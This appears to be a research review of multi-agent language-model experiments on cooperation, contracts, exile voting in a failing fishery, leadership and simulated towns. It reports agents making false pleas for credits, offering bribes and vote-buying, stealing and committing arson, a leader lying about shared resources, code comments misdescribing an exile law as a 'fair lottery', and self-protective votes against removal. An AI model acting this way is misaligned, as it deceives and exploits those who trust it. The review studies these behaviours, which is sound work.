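Reasoning has tended to help in shared-resource games. Reasoning-trained models did better than general ones in van Erven and colleagues' GovSim runs. Longer reasoning helped Gemini preserve an energy reserve but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok.

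These results are compatible if reasoning mainly helps an agent find what serves its own goal. In a public goods game, a selfish agent earns more by free-riding unless others respond. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents new identifiers every round, which made it hard to target a response at a particular agent. In a fishery that lasts for months, a selfish agent can do better by leaving fish in the lake. Reasoning would then lead to free-riding in the first game and restraint in the second. CoopEval's agents mostly justified their choices by self-interest, including when a remedy made cooperation the better choice.

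Some of the differences may also have little to do with reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in whether they reason before answering. Results are less consistent when only the reasoning setting of a single model changes. Gemini 3 Flash defected in CoopEval's one-shot games with and without reasoning. With more reasoning, o3-mini contributed more on average, but its highest setting also had the most free-riders and was tested in only one run. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that newer models without a reasoning step may behave like reasoning models because developers train them on text that reasoning models wrote.

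The self-interest explanation fits more of the evidence than the claim that reasoning is itself harmful. A direct test would vary one model's reasoning setting in two versions of a game, one in which defecting earns more and one in which a contract makes cooperating earn more. If the self-interest explanation is right, reasoning should reduce cooperation in the first version and increase it in the second.

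If this is right, more capable agents won't automatically cooperate. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for a different reason in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They argue that developers train and test AI systems against a world that doesn't react, but once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it. They recommend treating institutions as a basic part of AI design.

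### When a contract cannot cover everything

CoopEval's contracts can attach a payment to anything a player does, but real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation or verify every action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared the instructions designers give an AI system to incomplete contracts. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, apply the idea to agreements between agents. They argue that good rules aren't enough unless agents also care about others' welfare.

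In their example, two firms' agents build software together. A contract can require both to contribute, but it can't specify how hard they try, because nobody can measure effort. Suppose high and low effort have the same payoffs as cooperating and defecting in the first two rows of the opening table. Both agents then choose low effort and get 1 each instead of 2. The contract has stopped open defection, but the agents face the same dilemma over effort.

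The general model has a set of possible states of the world. A contract's language sorts them into groups, and the contract must apply the same rule to every state within a group. The theorem then assumes that, whatever rules the designer writes in this language, there is some chance of a state in which no welfare-maximising combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no selfish agent can gain by changing only its own action. For every set of rules *M*, it follows that

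Δ(*M*) = E[*W*\* − *W*(*M*)] > 0,

where *W*\* is the highest possible total payoff, *W*(*M*) is the total in the best equilibrium that selfish agents can reach under *M*, and E is the average over all states.

The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption, because if selfish agents sometimes can't reach the best outcome and can never exceed it, their average must fall short. The theorem guarantees only that the loss is above zero, and the loss can be tiny if the problematic states are rare. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails when a contract can cover everything, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they consider such contracts unrealistic. Their preprint concludes that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss, while the conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* uses the word "common" instead.

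Agents can close the gap if they give enough weight to the group. Huang and colleagues model a prosocial agent as one that maximises

*V* = *u* + *λW*,

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the total payoff and *λ* is the weight on the total. In the opening game, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and raises the total by 1, so an agent with *λ* above 1 always cooperates. The same holds for effort in the software example. But the agents have to know which action is best in the current state. Goodwill doesn't help if they are as ignorant as the contract's author.

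### Prosocial agents in practice

Huang and colleagues tested five models in prisoner's dilemmas with hidden effort. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest neither instruction. The table shows the agents' total payoff as a share of the best possible total, averaged over the models.

| Contract | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
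|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% | 99% |
| Agreed but not enforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Enforced by code | 39% | 87% | 100% |

Selfish agents behaved as the theory predicts. Under enforced contracts they cooperated 82 percent of the time, but they often made little effort. When effort wasn't part of the game, selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts differed by only 16 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

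The prosocial agents' success is less informative, because they were prompted to maximise the same total that the table reports. The middle column, which covers agents given no instruction about whom to serve, weakens the claim that contracts work only with prosocial agents. These agents achieved 89 percent under an agreement that nobody enforced, although four of the five models had shown almost no concern for others in separate one-shot games without a contract. Negotiating an agreement may be enough to make such agents keep to its spirit.

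In a version of the GovSim fishery, replacing selfish agents with prosocial ones raised the total gain by about 120 units and made the fish stock last four months longer. When fish growth was predictable, unenforced agreements raised the gain by about 32 units, while enforced contracts lowered it by about 28. The agents often set catch limits far too low and rarely changed them. The loss came from these badly written contracts rather than from the theoretical limit, since a contract could have specified the sustainable catch.

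### Can prosocial agents survive among selfish ones?

The main objection to prosocial agents is that selfish ones can exploit them. Huang and colleagues prove that in a strict social dilemma, every agent earns more if all cooperate in the best way than if all are selfish. But they acknowledge that a single defector can cause collapse and earn more than the others. Without a remedy, users who copy the highest earners will abandon agents that always cooperate.

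GPT-4o's results in the two studies illustrate this. It was the only one of Huang and colleagues' five models with a clearly prosocial weight, estimated at 4.1 or more. In CoopEval without a remedy, it scored −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected, and selection eliminated it. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that prosocial prompts and training work only if users and developers choose to adopt them.

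Huang and colleagues propose that agents check one another's code or prompts for prosociality before working together. Prosocial agents could then avoid selfish partners, much as Ren and colleagues' agents cut their links to defectors. But selfish agents will try to get around such a check, and a prompt may not reveal how a model behaves.

Contracts can protect prosocial agents from open defection, but not from partners that reduce their effort where nobody can measure it. Selection would then still favour agents that put in less effort, unless their partners eventually notice the poor work and go elsewhere. CoopEval includes selection and Huang and colleagues' experiments include hidden effort, but neither study tests the two together.

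## Agents that vote on who must leave a failing fishery

Fines and contracts can make cooperation worthwhile, but they can't provide enough fish for five agents when the lake can feed only four. In a September 2026 study, Rehm adapted Piatti and colleagues' fishery and let the agents write their own laws for such a shortage. They could limit catches, tax one another, support the poorest or remove a member.

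### Laws written as code

All five agents in a group run on the same model. After each harvest they discuss the state of the lake and may propose laws, each written as a short Python program. A law can set catch limits and penalties, move resources between the agents' savings and a common treasury, and remove agents from the game. A checker first runs each law on a copy of the fishery. If the law breaks a basic rule, for example by creating resources out of nothing, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to fix it.

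Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a preview of what the law would change immediately, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game". A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round until the agents repeal it. The simulated towns of Emergence World also have constitutions, but the fishery's laws are programs, so nobody has to interpret or enforce them. The agents also make the laws they live under, whereas in *Law in Silico* (2025) a separate AI module rewrites the laws for the simulated citizens.

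### One departure, then two, then four

In the shortfall version, the lake's capacity drops from 100 units to 85, 70 and then 56. If the group takes half the capacity each round, it gets 50, 42.5 and 35 units in the first three rounds and 28 in each of the other nine, about 380 in total. Each agent needs 7 units a round, so five agents need 420 over the game and four need 336. The catch can therefore meet the group's needs if one agent leaves early.

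The longer the group waits, the more agents must leave. When the lake is full at 56 units, the group can save itself by losing one of its five agents. If all five stay and take 7 units each, the remaining 21 double to 42. The sustainable yield is then 21, which feeds three agents, so two must leave. After one more such round, the stock is 14 and the yield is 7, which feeds one agent, so four must leave.

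Groups running on GPT-5.4 Mini behaved similarly. Their agents took about 7 units each, never proposed removing anyone, and ran out of fish after seven rounds in every run.

### Survival with and without laws

Rehm tested eight models with five runs each, so every figure below covers 40 runs. A run counts as a success if it lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves, even if the agents have voted members out. The survivor count is the number of agents still active at the end, or zero if the run ended early.

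| Fishery | Success without laws | Success with laws | Average survivors without laws | Average survivors with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack (yield 50) | 52.5% | 75.0% | 3.12 | 3.98 |
| Edge (yield falls to 32.5) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Shortfall (yield falls to 28) | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With slack, law-making raised the number of successful runs from 21 to 30. This difference is significant on its own (*p* = 0.035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (*p* = 0.21). The effect also varied a lot between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, which is nearly half of the net gain, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. Without laws, most of Mistral Large 3's agents starved even though they had never overfished the lake, so some groups needed a rule requiring them to take more fish.

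In the shortfall, laws made no difference to the average number of survivors. The one group that avoided starvation ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a law to remove four of its five members partway through the game. One of the four wrote the law, and three of them voted for it. The agent it spared voted against it. The run counts as a success, although only one agent was left to fish.

### Reasoning, a treasury and a dictator

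Three further versions of the shortfall each changed one thing. In the first, agents reasoned at length before proposing and voting. In the second, the treasury started with 100 units, which the agents could use only by passing a law to distribute them. In the third, one agent could enact any valid law without a vote, and no law could remove that agent.

| Shortfall version | Successful runs | Average survivors | Exile bills passed |
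|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 of 40 | 0.45 | 5 of 147 |
| Extended reasoning | 11 of 40 | 0.82 | 47 of 156 |
| Starting treasury | 11 of 40 | 1.40 | 5 of 49 |
| Dictator | 6 of 40 | 0.47 | 32 of 32 |

Groups with reasoning succeeded as often as groups with the treasury, but for the opposite reason. All eleven successes with reasoning came from shrinking the group. Agents proposed exile about as often as they did without reasoning, but passed it far more often. However, 29 of the 47 bills that passed came from GPT-5.4 Nano, which had proposed none without reasoning. Agents also removed more members than an early law would have needed to remove. The 15 reasoning groups that reached the last round had just over two members left on average, although the lake could have fed four.

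With a treasury, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members, and exile proposals became much rarer. This is partly because the treasury removes the shortfall. The lake supplies 7 units a round less than five agents need, so the treasury's 100 units could cover the gap for fourteen rounds, longer than the game. More surprisingly, 29 groups still failed. All the successes came from Qwen 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, and the other five models never succeeded. One Mistral Small 4 group passed a law that topped up the poorest agents' savings without subtracting the money from the treasury, so the checker cancelled the payment every time.

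Voting doesn't seem to be the only obstacle. Under a dictator, every exile bill took effect, yet only six groups succeeded, four running on Qwen 3.5 122B and two on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three of the other models, the dictator never proposed an exile. Dictators also enacted slightly fewer laws than majorities did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the vote.

### Why exile bills failed

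Across the three fisheries with ordinary majority voting, agents made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531. They passed 35 percent of proposed catch limits and 23 percent of proposed welfare payments. Exile bills whose preview named somebody made up 17 percent of all proposals, but only 1.6 percent of these bills passed.

Self-interest explains part of this. Nearly all exile bills set a rule, such as "keep as many agents as the lake can feed", instead of naming agents, so the agent that wrote a bill learned whom it would exile only from the preview. In the shortfall runs without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own bill 66 percent of the time when the preview named only other agents, and 19 percent when it included them. With extended reasoning, the figures were 94 and 39 percent.

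But agents were also reluctant to vote for bills that would spare them. Under ordinary voting in the shortfall, they voted for such bills only 18 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for bills that would remove them. Of the 118 bills that named somebody, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, often including the bill's author, and only one of the 91 passed. A voter could reasonably object to losing two or three members when one early departure would have been enough, though by the time of some of these votes the lake may no longer have been able to support four agents.

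### The same removal, now or later

Some exile laws contain a condition that the lake hasn't yet met, such as a stock below 10 units, so the preview shows nobody leaving. In the shortfall, these bills passed more often than bills that named somebody, but they may also have differed in other ways. Rehm tested whether the delay itself mattered by asking all eight models to vote on edited versions of a real law by Mistral Small 4.

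The law limits catches when the stock is low and removes any agent that still can't cover its needs. With a threshold just above the current stock, it removes an agent immediately, and the preview shows which one. With a threshold of 10, it has no immediate effect. The immediate version won 8.3 percent of the votes and the delayed version won 54.7 percent. Matching versions that protected the same agent instead of removing it won 60.1 and 63.0 percent, so delay alone made little difference. Voters objected much more strongly to removing an agent now than to removing one later.

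The original comparison changed the timing and the naming together. A follow-up separated them:

| | Removal now | Removal later |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot doesn't name the agent | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Ballot names the agent | 9.3% | 33.0% |

Timing mattered more than naming the agent to be removed. Naming the voter reduced support for a later removal from 54 to 15 percent, while naming a peer reduced it only from 56 to 51 percent.

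The voters understood what the law would do. In two thirds of the votes on the delayed version, the agent's written reason mentioned the removal, and this rose to 80 percent when the ballot showed the code instead of the summary. Rehm attributes the difference in votes to how the choice is presented to the agents. But the two laws also differ in substance. A removal that depends on a future crisis may never happen, and voters who dislike exile have good reason to prefer a law that will probably not exile anyone. In the live games, agents passed 66 exile laws whose preview named nobody, and only 24 of these were in runs that later removed a member, compared with 28 of the 31 laws whose preview named somebody.

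Groups that delay are also more likely to pass a law too late to help. In the shortfall, groups that first removed someone in the opening three rounds succeeded in all seven runs, while those that waited until the second half of the game succeeded in one of six. These samples are small, and groups that act early may simply be better organised, but the pattern fits the arithmetic of the shrinking lake.

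### How wording steers sacrifice

Another test used a simpler law that removes one named agent, either a peer or the voter. Rehm put one of eleven notes, or no note, at the top of the prompt and collected 5,760 votes. The table shows the share of votes in favour for some of the notes. The first two columns average over slack, edge and shortfall.

| Note in the prompt | Remove a peer | Remove oneself | Remove oneself, shortfall only |
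|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Put your own survival first | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| The removed agent leaves unharmed | 51.2% | 21.2% | 42.5% |
| The removed agent won't survive long | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |

In the shortfall, agents' acceptance of their own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 percent, depending on the note. Each of the two notes is a short paragraph, although Rehm attributes the difference to a single sentence. The note about duty calls it a virtue to pass hard rules that make a fellow agent leave, and promises that personal sacrifice "will be rewarded at the end of the game through communal survival". It combines a value, an endorsement of the law and a promise. Rehm acknowledges that the result is an upper bound on the effect of framing alone.

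The duty note made agents more willing to sacrifice themselves but hardly changed their votes on removing a peer. This is more informative than the unsurprising result that agents told to be selfish became selfish. The note also changed very little when the lake had enough for everyone, so its effect depended on the sacrifice being useful.

Agents in this test answered one-off questions with no game afterward, so an agent that voted for its own removal lost nothing. In live shortfall games, where a bill that passed would take effect, agents almost never voted for bills that removed them, although those bills usually removed others as well.

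The due-process note reduced support for removing a peer by 28 percentage points, while the note that the peer wouldn't survive reduced it by 10. Rehm concludes that due process deters agents more than a peer's death does. But the due-process note permits removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, and the proposed law met none of these conditions. A yes vote would have broken a stated rule, whereas the note about death contained no rule to break. The result may therefore reflect obedience to rules more than how agents value a life. It is still useful to designers, because a clear procedural rule reduced support for removal more than a description of the harm did.

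Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90 percent of the ballots under every note, including the notes under which most of them voted yes, so an agent's stated concern is a poor guide to its vote. The ballot asked about such concerns directly, which probably raised the number.

Extended reasoning made agents more willing to leave. In the five models tested with and without it, reasoning changed 155 votes on the agent's own removal from no to yes and 44 from yes to no. As in the public goods games and fisheries, reasoning probably helps agents pursue the goal they take from the prompt. Here the prompt describes a group in danger and doesn't tell the voter to put itself first.

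False information can also change votes. In an exploratory test with Qwen 3.5 Flash, Rehm searched for a message that would win votes for removing an agent from a lake with plenty of fish. The successful message was presented as an official correction. It claimed that food was short and that the agent had consented to removal and would receive support afterwards. Votes for removal rose from 3 of 40 to 37 of 40.

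### Is refusing to exile a failure?

Refusing every exile during the shortfall is a failure if the measure is the number of survivors. If nobody leaves and there are no other resources, all five agents eventually stop operating, including the one the others wanted to protect. An agent that votes against its own removal gains only if another agent leaves in its place or the game ends before the agents stop operating.

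In other fisheries, the same reluctance to exile members did a lot of good. Of the 366 bills under ordinary voting that named somebody, 248 were in the two fisheries where all five agents could have survived with good management. With slack alone there were 91 such bills, and no one had to leave. A group that readily exiled members would have removed many of them needlessly, and would also be easily misled by the kind of false alarm that persuaded Qwen 3.5 Flash.

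The bills were often unfair too. One by Qwen 3.5 Flash removed agents according to their position in a list. Comments in the law that left only one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent described a "fair lottery", but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had started together, so in effect it kept the agent listed first.

The voting pattern looks more like self-protection combined with a dislike of doing immediate harm than like adherence to a moral principle. An agent that thought it wrong to expel a member for the good of the rest should also have rejected the delayed law, but more than half of the votes were for it. A strong presumption against exile is defensible when scarcity is uncertain or other remedies remain, but in a confirmed shortfall it leaves everyone worse off unless the agents can agree on an exception.

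Such an exception could require proof that the lake can't feed everyone, remove as few agents as possible and choose them by a real lottery before the stock declines. Agents would vote without knowing who would lose, which should weaken the self-interest that defeated so many bills. Their laws could use random numbers, so they could have written this one, but Rehm's controlled votes did not include a lottery. Testing one would be a good next step, especially in comparison with a version in which the treasury supports whoever leaves.

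Votes for removal show little about whether agents consider exile acceptable unless the agents can refuse to vote. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a game called Exclusion, in which every agent must name another for removal each round and the group wins by shrinking to a set size. Agents that remove one another in this game are following the rules, so their votes mainly show how well they coordinate.

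### Electing a leader instead

Agents can also elect a leader to advise them instead of voting on each law. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, tested this in a fishery where eight agents shared a lake for six rounds and the remaining fish multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3. In groups with elections, four of the agents were candidates, prompted with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive. Each round, the candidates published plans for the lake and the other four agents voted. The winner led the discussion, but every agent still decided privately how much to catch.

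Across all models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 percent more in total than groups without leaders, and their lakes lasted 128.6 percent longer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o agents that were encouraged to be honest.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Rounds survived | Runs that lasted all six rounds | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 63% | 0.79 |
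| Fixed, average of four types | 167 | 3.8 | 53% | 0.85 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% | 0.97 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% | 0.78 |

The comparison with leaderless groups exaggerates the effect of elections, because those groups also had no written plans and no members with prosocial personalities. Fixed leaders are a better comparison. Across all models, groups with elected leaders harvested 16.7 percent more in total and survived 35.5 percent longer than groups with fixed leaders. In the GPT-4o groups, a permanent prosocial leader did even better than elected ones, so the main advantage of an election was that it usually kept a competitive leader out of power. Competitive candidates often received no votes.

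Candidates who lost the election kept fishing. In GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate took 11.5 units a round, while the altruistic and prosocial ones took 4.7 each. At the average growth rate, an equal share of a full lake's sustainable yield was 6.25 units. The agents in this fishery can't starve, so the altruistic and prosocial candidates could take less than their share without risk. If they had needed at least 7 units a round to keep running, taking 4.7 would have shut them down. The elections help with coordination, but they provide little evidence about how agents would act if the lake couldn't feed everyone.

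A leader who can take more than the others is much more dangerous than one who can only advise. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four agents share a pool of money that doubles each round after they withdraw from it. Leaders are unelected and choose last. A "boss" has the same limit as everyone else, while a "king" can take everything that remains. Across the six models in the main comparison, the pool lasted all twelve rounds in 90 percent of runs with equal agents, 47 percent with a boss and 23 percent with a king. When the king could also lie about the size of the pool, it lasted in 13 percent of runs.

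These failures had little to do with arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable withdrawal in all 50 test questions, yet its groups with a king emptied the pool in the first round. GPT-4o's pool survived every run with a king, but in the example run the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as a selfish but patient king would also do.

### Artificial Leviathan

In an earlier simulation, described in *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), agents submitted to a ruler without an election. The simulation drew on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people without a government live in constant fear of one another and will give up their freedom to a sovereign in return for safety.

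Nine agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo each started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. They could farm, trade, donate or rob. The victim of a robbery could fight back or concede. An agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate and could no longer resist it. In return, the robber was supposed to protect it from others.

In one typical run, all the agents had submitted to a single ruler by day 21. Across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39 percent of actions before the agents had a single ruler to 4 percent afterwards, while farming rose from 48 to 74 percent and trade from 13 to 23 percent. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a move from Hobbes's state of nature to a peaceful commonwealth.

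Much of this outcome follows from the rules. Submission was permanent, and when a superior conceded to someone stronger, all its subordinates went with it. The number of independent agents could only fall, so the society had to end up with one ruler as long as agents kept conceding occasionally. The prompt also included an instruction for victims to concede after losing many fights to the same robber. Agents that could remember only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to reach a single ruler, as one would expect if they had to remember their defeats before conceding.

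Hunger probably did not cause the early robberies. An agent with 10 units of land harvested 5 units of food on an average day of farming, five times what it ate. But the prompt described the agents as self-centred, stated that ethics did not restrain them and suggested that they could get food by robbing. The ruler also did not have to be especially strong. An agent whose strength was one standard deviation above a rival's won only about 55 percent of their fights, so an agent could come to rule through a run of lucky wins.

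The fall in violence is also weaker evidence of welfare than it seems. Resisted robberies dropped from 31 to 1 percent of actions, but subordinates were not allowed to resist their superior. The study's measures count what agents did, not how much food subordinates kept. A ruler that takes whatever it wants from agents that can't refuse would look peaceful by these measures.

A later simulation of state formation, *MASS* (2026), reports a similar change. Agents spent about 23 percent of society's resources on conflict before a government emerged and less than 10 percent afterwards. *MASS* presents this as support for the theory that states need conflict to form, but testing that theory would require comparing these societies with ones that start out peaceful. The obvious test of Hobbes's argument is to let subordinates leave their ruler at any time and see how many stay.

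## Emergence World and its five simulated towns

Agents can live in peace and still die out, although Dai and colleagues took a fall in robbery as a sign that their society worked. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents in one town committed two offences and were all dead within a week, while those in another committed 683 and all survived.

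The towns had the same map, rules and ten characters, and differed only in the language models that ran the characters. Four towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth used all four models. The characters could visit more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station, and had more than 120 tools for actions such as sending messages, writing blogs, hugging and punching. They kept memories and diaries, and received live news and New York's weather.

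### How an agent stays alive

Each agent has four needs, measured from 0 to 100: knowledge, self-care, influence and energy. Of these, only running out of energy is fatal. Energy falls constantly, and the agent's prompt includes the warning "YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%". To restore energy, an agent has to go home and spend compute credits, the town's currency.

Each agent starts with three credits. Every few days, agents can present their achievements at a monument called Victory Arch, and their peers vote on who should receive new credits. Agents can also give credits to one another or steal them. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, but the victim and anyone nearby know who did it.

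Agents can vote to change the town's constitution, remove a member or create a new member. A proposal passes if 70 percent of all agents support it. The proposer's vote counts automatically, so a proposal in a town of ten needs six more votes. An AI administrator that doesn't live in the town then carries out the decision.

Agents die only by running out of energy or losing a removal vote, so no agent can be beaten to death. Arson could still endanger an agent, because a burning building is closed for four hours and its owner can't recharge there.

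The appendices don't give the size of the grants or the price of a recharge, so we can't calculate how many agents a town could support. But all ten agents survived in two of the towns, so the rules must have allowed ten agents to earn enough. The other towns had the same rules, so an unavoidable shortfall did not cause the deaths there.

### Rules that also suggest the offence

The prompt describes violence as criminal and theft as illegal, and the arson tool's description calls arson "an extreme criminal act". But the prompt also lists punching and intimidating others as ways to restore influence, just before it describes violence as a crime. Some characters' instructions are also provocative. The conflict mediator is told to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation, and the intelligence specialist is told to take what it can.

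An offence in these towns is therefore poor evidence that a model is violent by nature. Comparing the towns is more informative, because the models responded very differently to the same mixed message.

It is less clear whether lying was against the rules. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts, but the prompt and founding constitution in their appendices do not ban it, and elsewhere they class it as behaviour that breaks no explicit rule.

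### Survivors and offences

The offence totals below come from *Emergence World*, the announcement by Emergence AI, which built the towns. An agent makes a false plea when it asks for credits while falsely claiming to have none. The researchers confirmed these pleas against the town's records.

| Town | Alive at the end | Offences | Confirmed false pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
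| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 (237 in the study's breakdown) | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, within four days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 0 |

The Gemini agents fought and burned buildings throughout the run, but evidently kept earning credits and recharging. The disorder didn't kill them, because theft only moves credits between agents and punches aren't fatal. According to ThePrint, their constitution taxed harmony and subsidised chaos.

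The GPT-5-mini agents did very little. They cast no votes on proposals, and fewer than a quarter of the buildings were visited by three or more of them. Emergence AI reports that the agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive. Akkil and colleagues label this town "dysfunction", but their definition of that label requires an intact population, and the town meets their definition of collapse instead.

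Frequent crime doesn't have to end in extinction. The Grok town, often described as destroyed by crime, and the Gemini town both averaged about 46 offences a day over the time each lasted. Grok's offences came faster at the start, which may have mattered. The town turned violent within hours, when one agent punched another and the victim hit back.

One Grok agent's behaviour suggests another cause. It told the others that its energy was at zero and that it was dying, but it held about 15 credits and never recharged. If its report was accurate, it ran out of energy despite having credits to spend. The study doesn't reconstruct the cause of each death, so it is unclear how many Grok agents died because they lacked credits and how many had credits but didn't use them.

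Survival can be mistaken for order. OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says that both Claude and Gemini "maintained order". As far as crime goes, that is true of Claude's town but not of Gemini's, which had more recorded offences than the other four combined.

### A town without crime

On the first day, the Claude agents passed a dozen measures, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public research claims must be testable. By the end of the simulation, they had added 32 articles to the constitution. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of the votes were in favour.

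Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85 percent as a sign of rubber-stamping. heise online's *Research simulation* joked that either all the laws were sensible or the town resembled East Germany. The voting rule may explain part of the town's high approval rate. A proposal passes automatically once six agents besides the proposer support it, and the town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so opposition from agents who came late would not have been recorded. Even so, only about seven of the 332 recorded votes can have been against, which is very few given that the agents' prompt told them not to vote for everything.

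The town's record on honesty was worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a classifier, searched all 70,489 actions in the five towns for possible deception, and the researchers compared its findings with the credit ledger and other logs. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent asked for help on false grounds. In a typical message, an agent that still had credits to spend wrote, "0 CC, I will shut down, send me 1" (CC stands for compute credits).

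The researchers checked 28 suspected deceptions in the mixed town against the ledger and could confirm only 12. Some of the others were true reports of theft or arson that the classifier had wrongly flagged as deceptions.

The Claude town's 18 confirmed false pleas were the most of any town, but that count overstates how much more dishonest its agents were. The researchers counted a plea once for each recipient, so a lie told to five neighbours became five cases. The town's 29 flagged messages, including 11 from openly declared experiments with false claims, came from only about six episodes. The Claude town also lasted much longer than the Grok town, and both had roughly one confirmed false plea a day.

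All 29 messages date from day 10 or later. A week-long test would have found no crime in the town and detected no lies.

### How a false plea exploits mutual aid

If the agents in a town expect one another to give a credit to anyone about to shut down, this norm works as insurance. An agent that misses a grant can survive on its neighbours' help and return the favour later. The norm depends on agents asking for help only when they need it.

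If an agent with three credits falsely claims to have none and persuades nine neighbours to send it one each, it ends up with twelve. Neighbours who also started with three are left with two. The town's total number of credits is unchanged, and nobody dies that day. But when another agent really runs out, its neighbours have less to give and more reason to doubt it.

If a donor values a neighbour's survival at *v* credits and a share *q* of pleas is true, giving one credit makes sense as long as *qv* is greater than 1. With *v* = 5, donors should stop giving once fewer than one plea in five is true. Honest agents in need then die as well. Each lie therefore benefits the liar but reduces the trust that all the agents share, much as each catch reduces the shared stock of fish in the lake.

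Such a lie works only among agents willing to help. It would have gained nothing in the competitive version of the Energy Society, where agents ignored every request for a donation. But generosity alone doesn't explain where the lies occurred. Agents in the Claude town voluntarily transferred 0.81 credits per agent per day, less than those in the Gemini town (1.40) or the mixed one (4.44).

Akkil and colleagues don't report how many of the false pleas brought in credits, and everyone in the Claude town survived. The pleas are therefore evidence that agents tried to exploit mutual aid, but not that the attempts damaged it. Each agent's prompt also lists the other residents with a "credit bracket", so if the brackets were narrow enough, a donor could have noticed that a neighbour claiming to have nothing was fairly rich.

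Agents offered other corrupt deals but rarely completed them. In the Grok town, agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two traded votes and no completed bribe. In one of the two vote trades, the agent that had received the credits gave them back.

### Behaviour in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it, which they call normative drift. They compared each model's offences as a share of its actions in its own town and in the mixed one:

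| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Rate in its own town | Rate in the mixed town | Offences in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude | 2 | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

The change for Grok is by far the largest. Its three agents committed 10 offences in 2,277 actions, but would have committed about 105 at the Grok town's rate. The researchers suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained them.

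However, this could happen without the agents absorbing any norm. Offences in the Grok town came in chains of retaliation. If each offence provokes *r* others on average, one unprovoked offence leads to 1/(1 − *r*) offences in total, including itself. With *r* = 0.9 the total is ten, and with *r* = 0 it is one. Placing the same agents among neighbours that don't retaliate could thus cut their offences to a tenth without making them less ready to start a fight.

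The characters also differed, because Grok played all ten in its own town but only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist in the mixed one. A fairer comparison would use the same three characters in both towns.

The Claude agents committed three offences in 8,168 actions, all by Kade in a single episode. Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no offences.

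Kade had also committed none in the Claude town, but it took only 1,826 actions there. Even if it offended at the same rate in both towns, it would have had about a one in four chance of committing no offences in that many actions. It also wasn't provoked in the same way, since no neighbour in the Claude town burned its home. The episode shows that a Claude agent can retaliate when severely provoked. It isn't evidence of gradual drift, which would involve repeated offences or attacks on agents that had done it no harm. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, agents copied a cheat after seeing it succeed, without any provocation.

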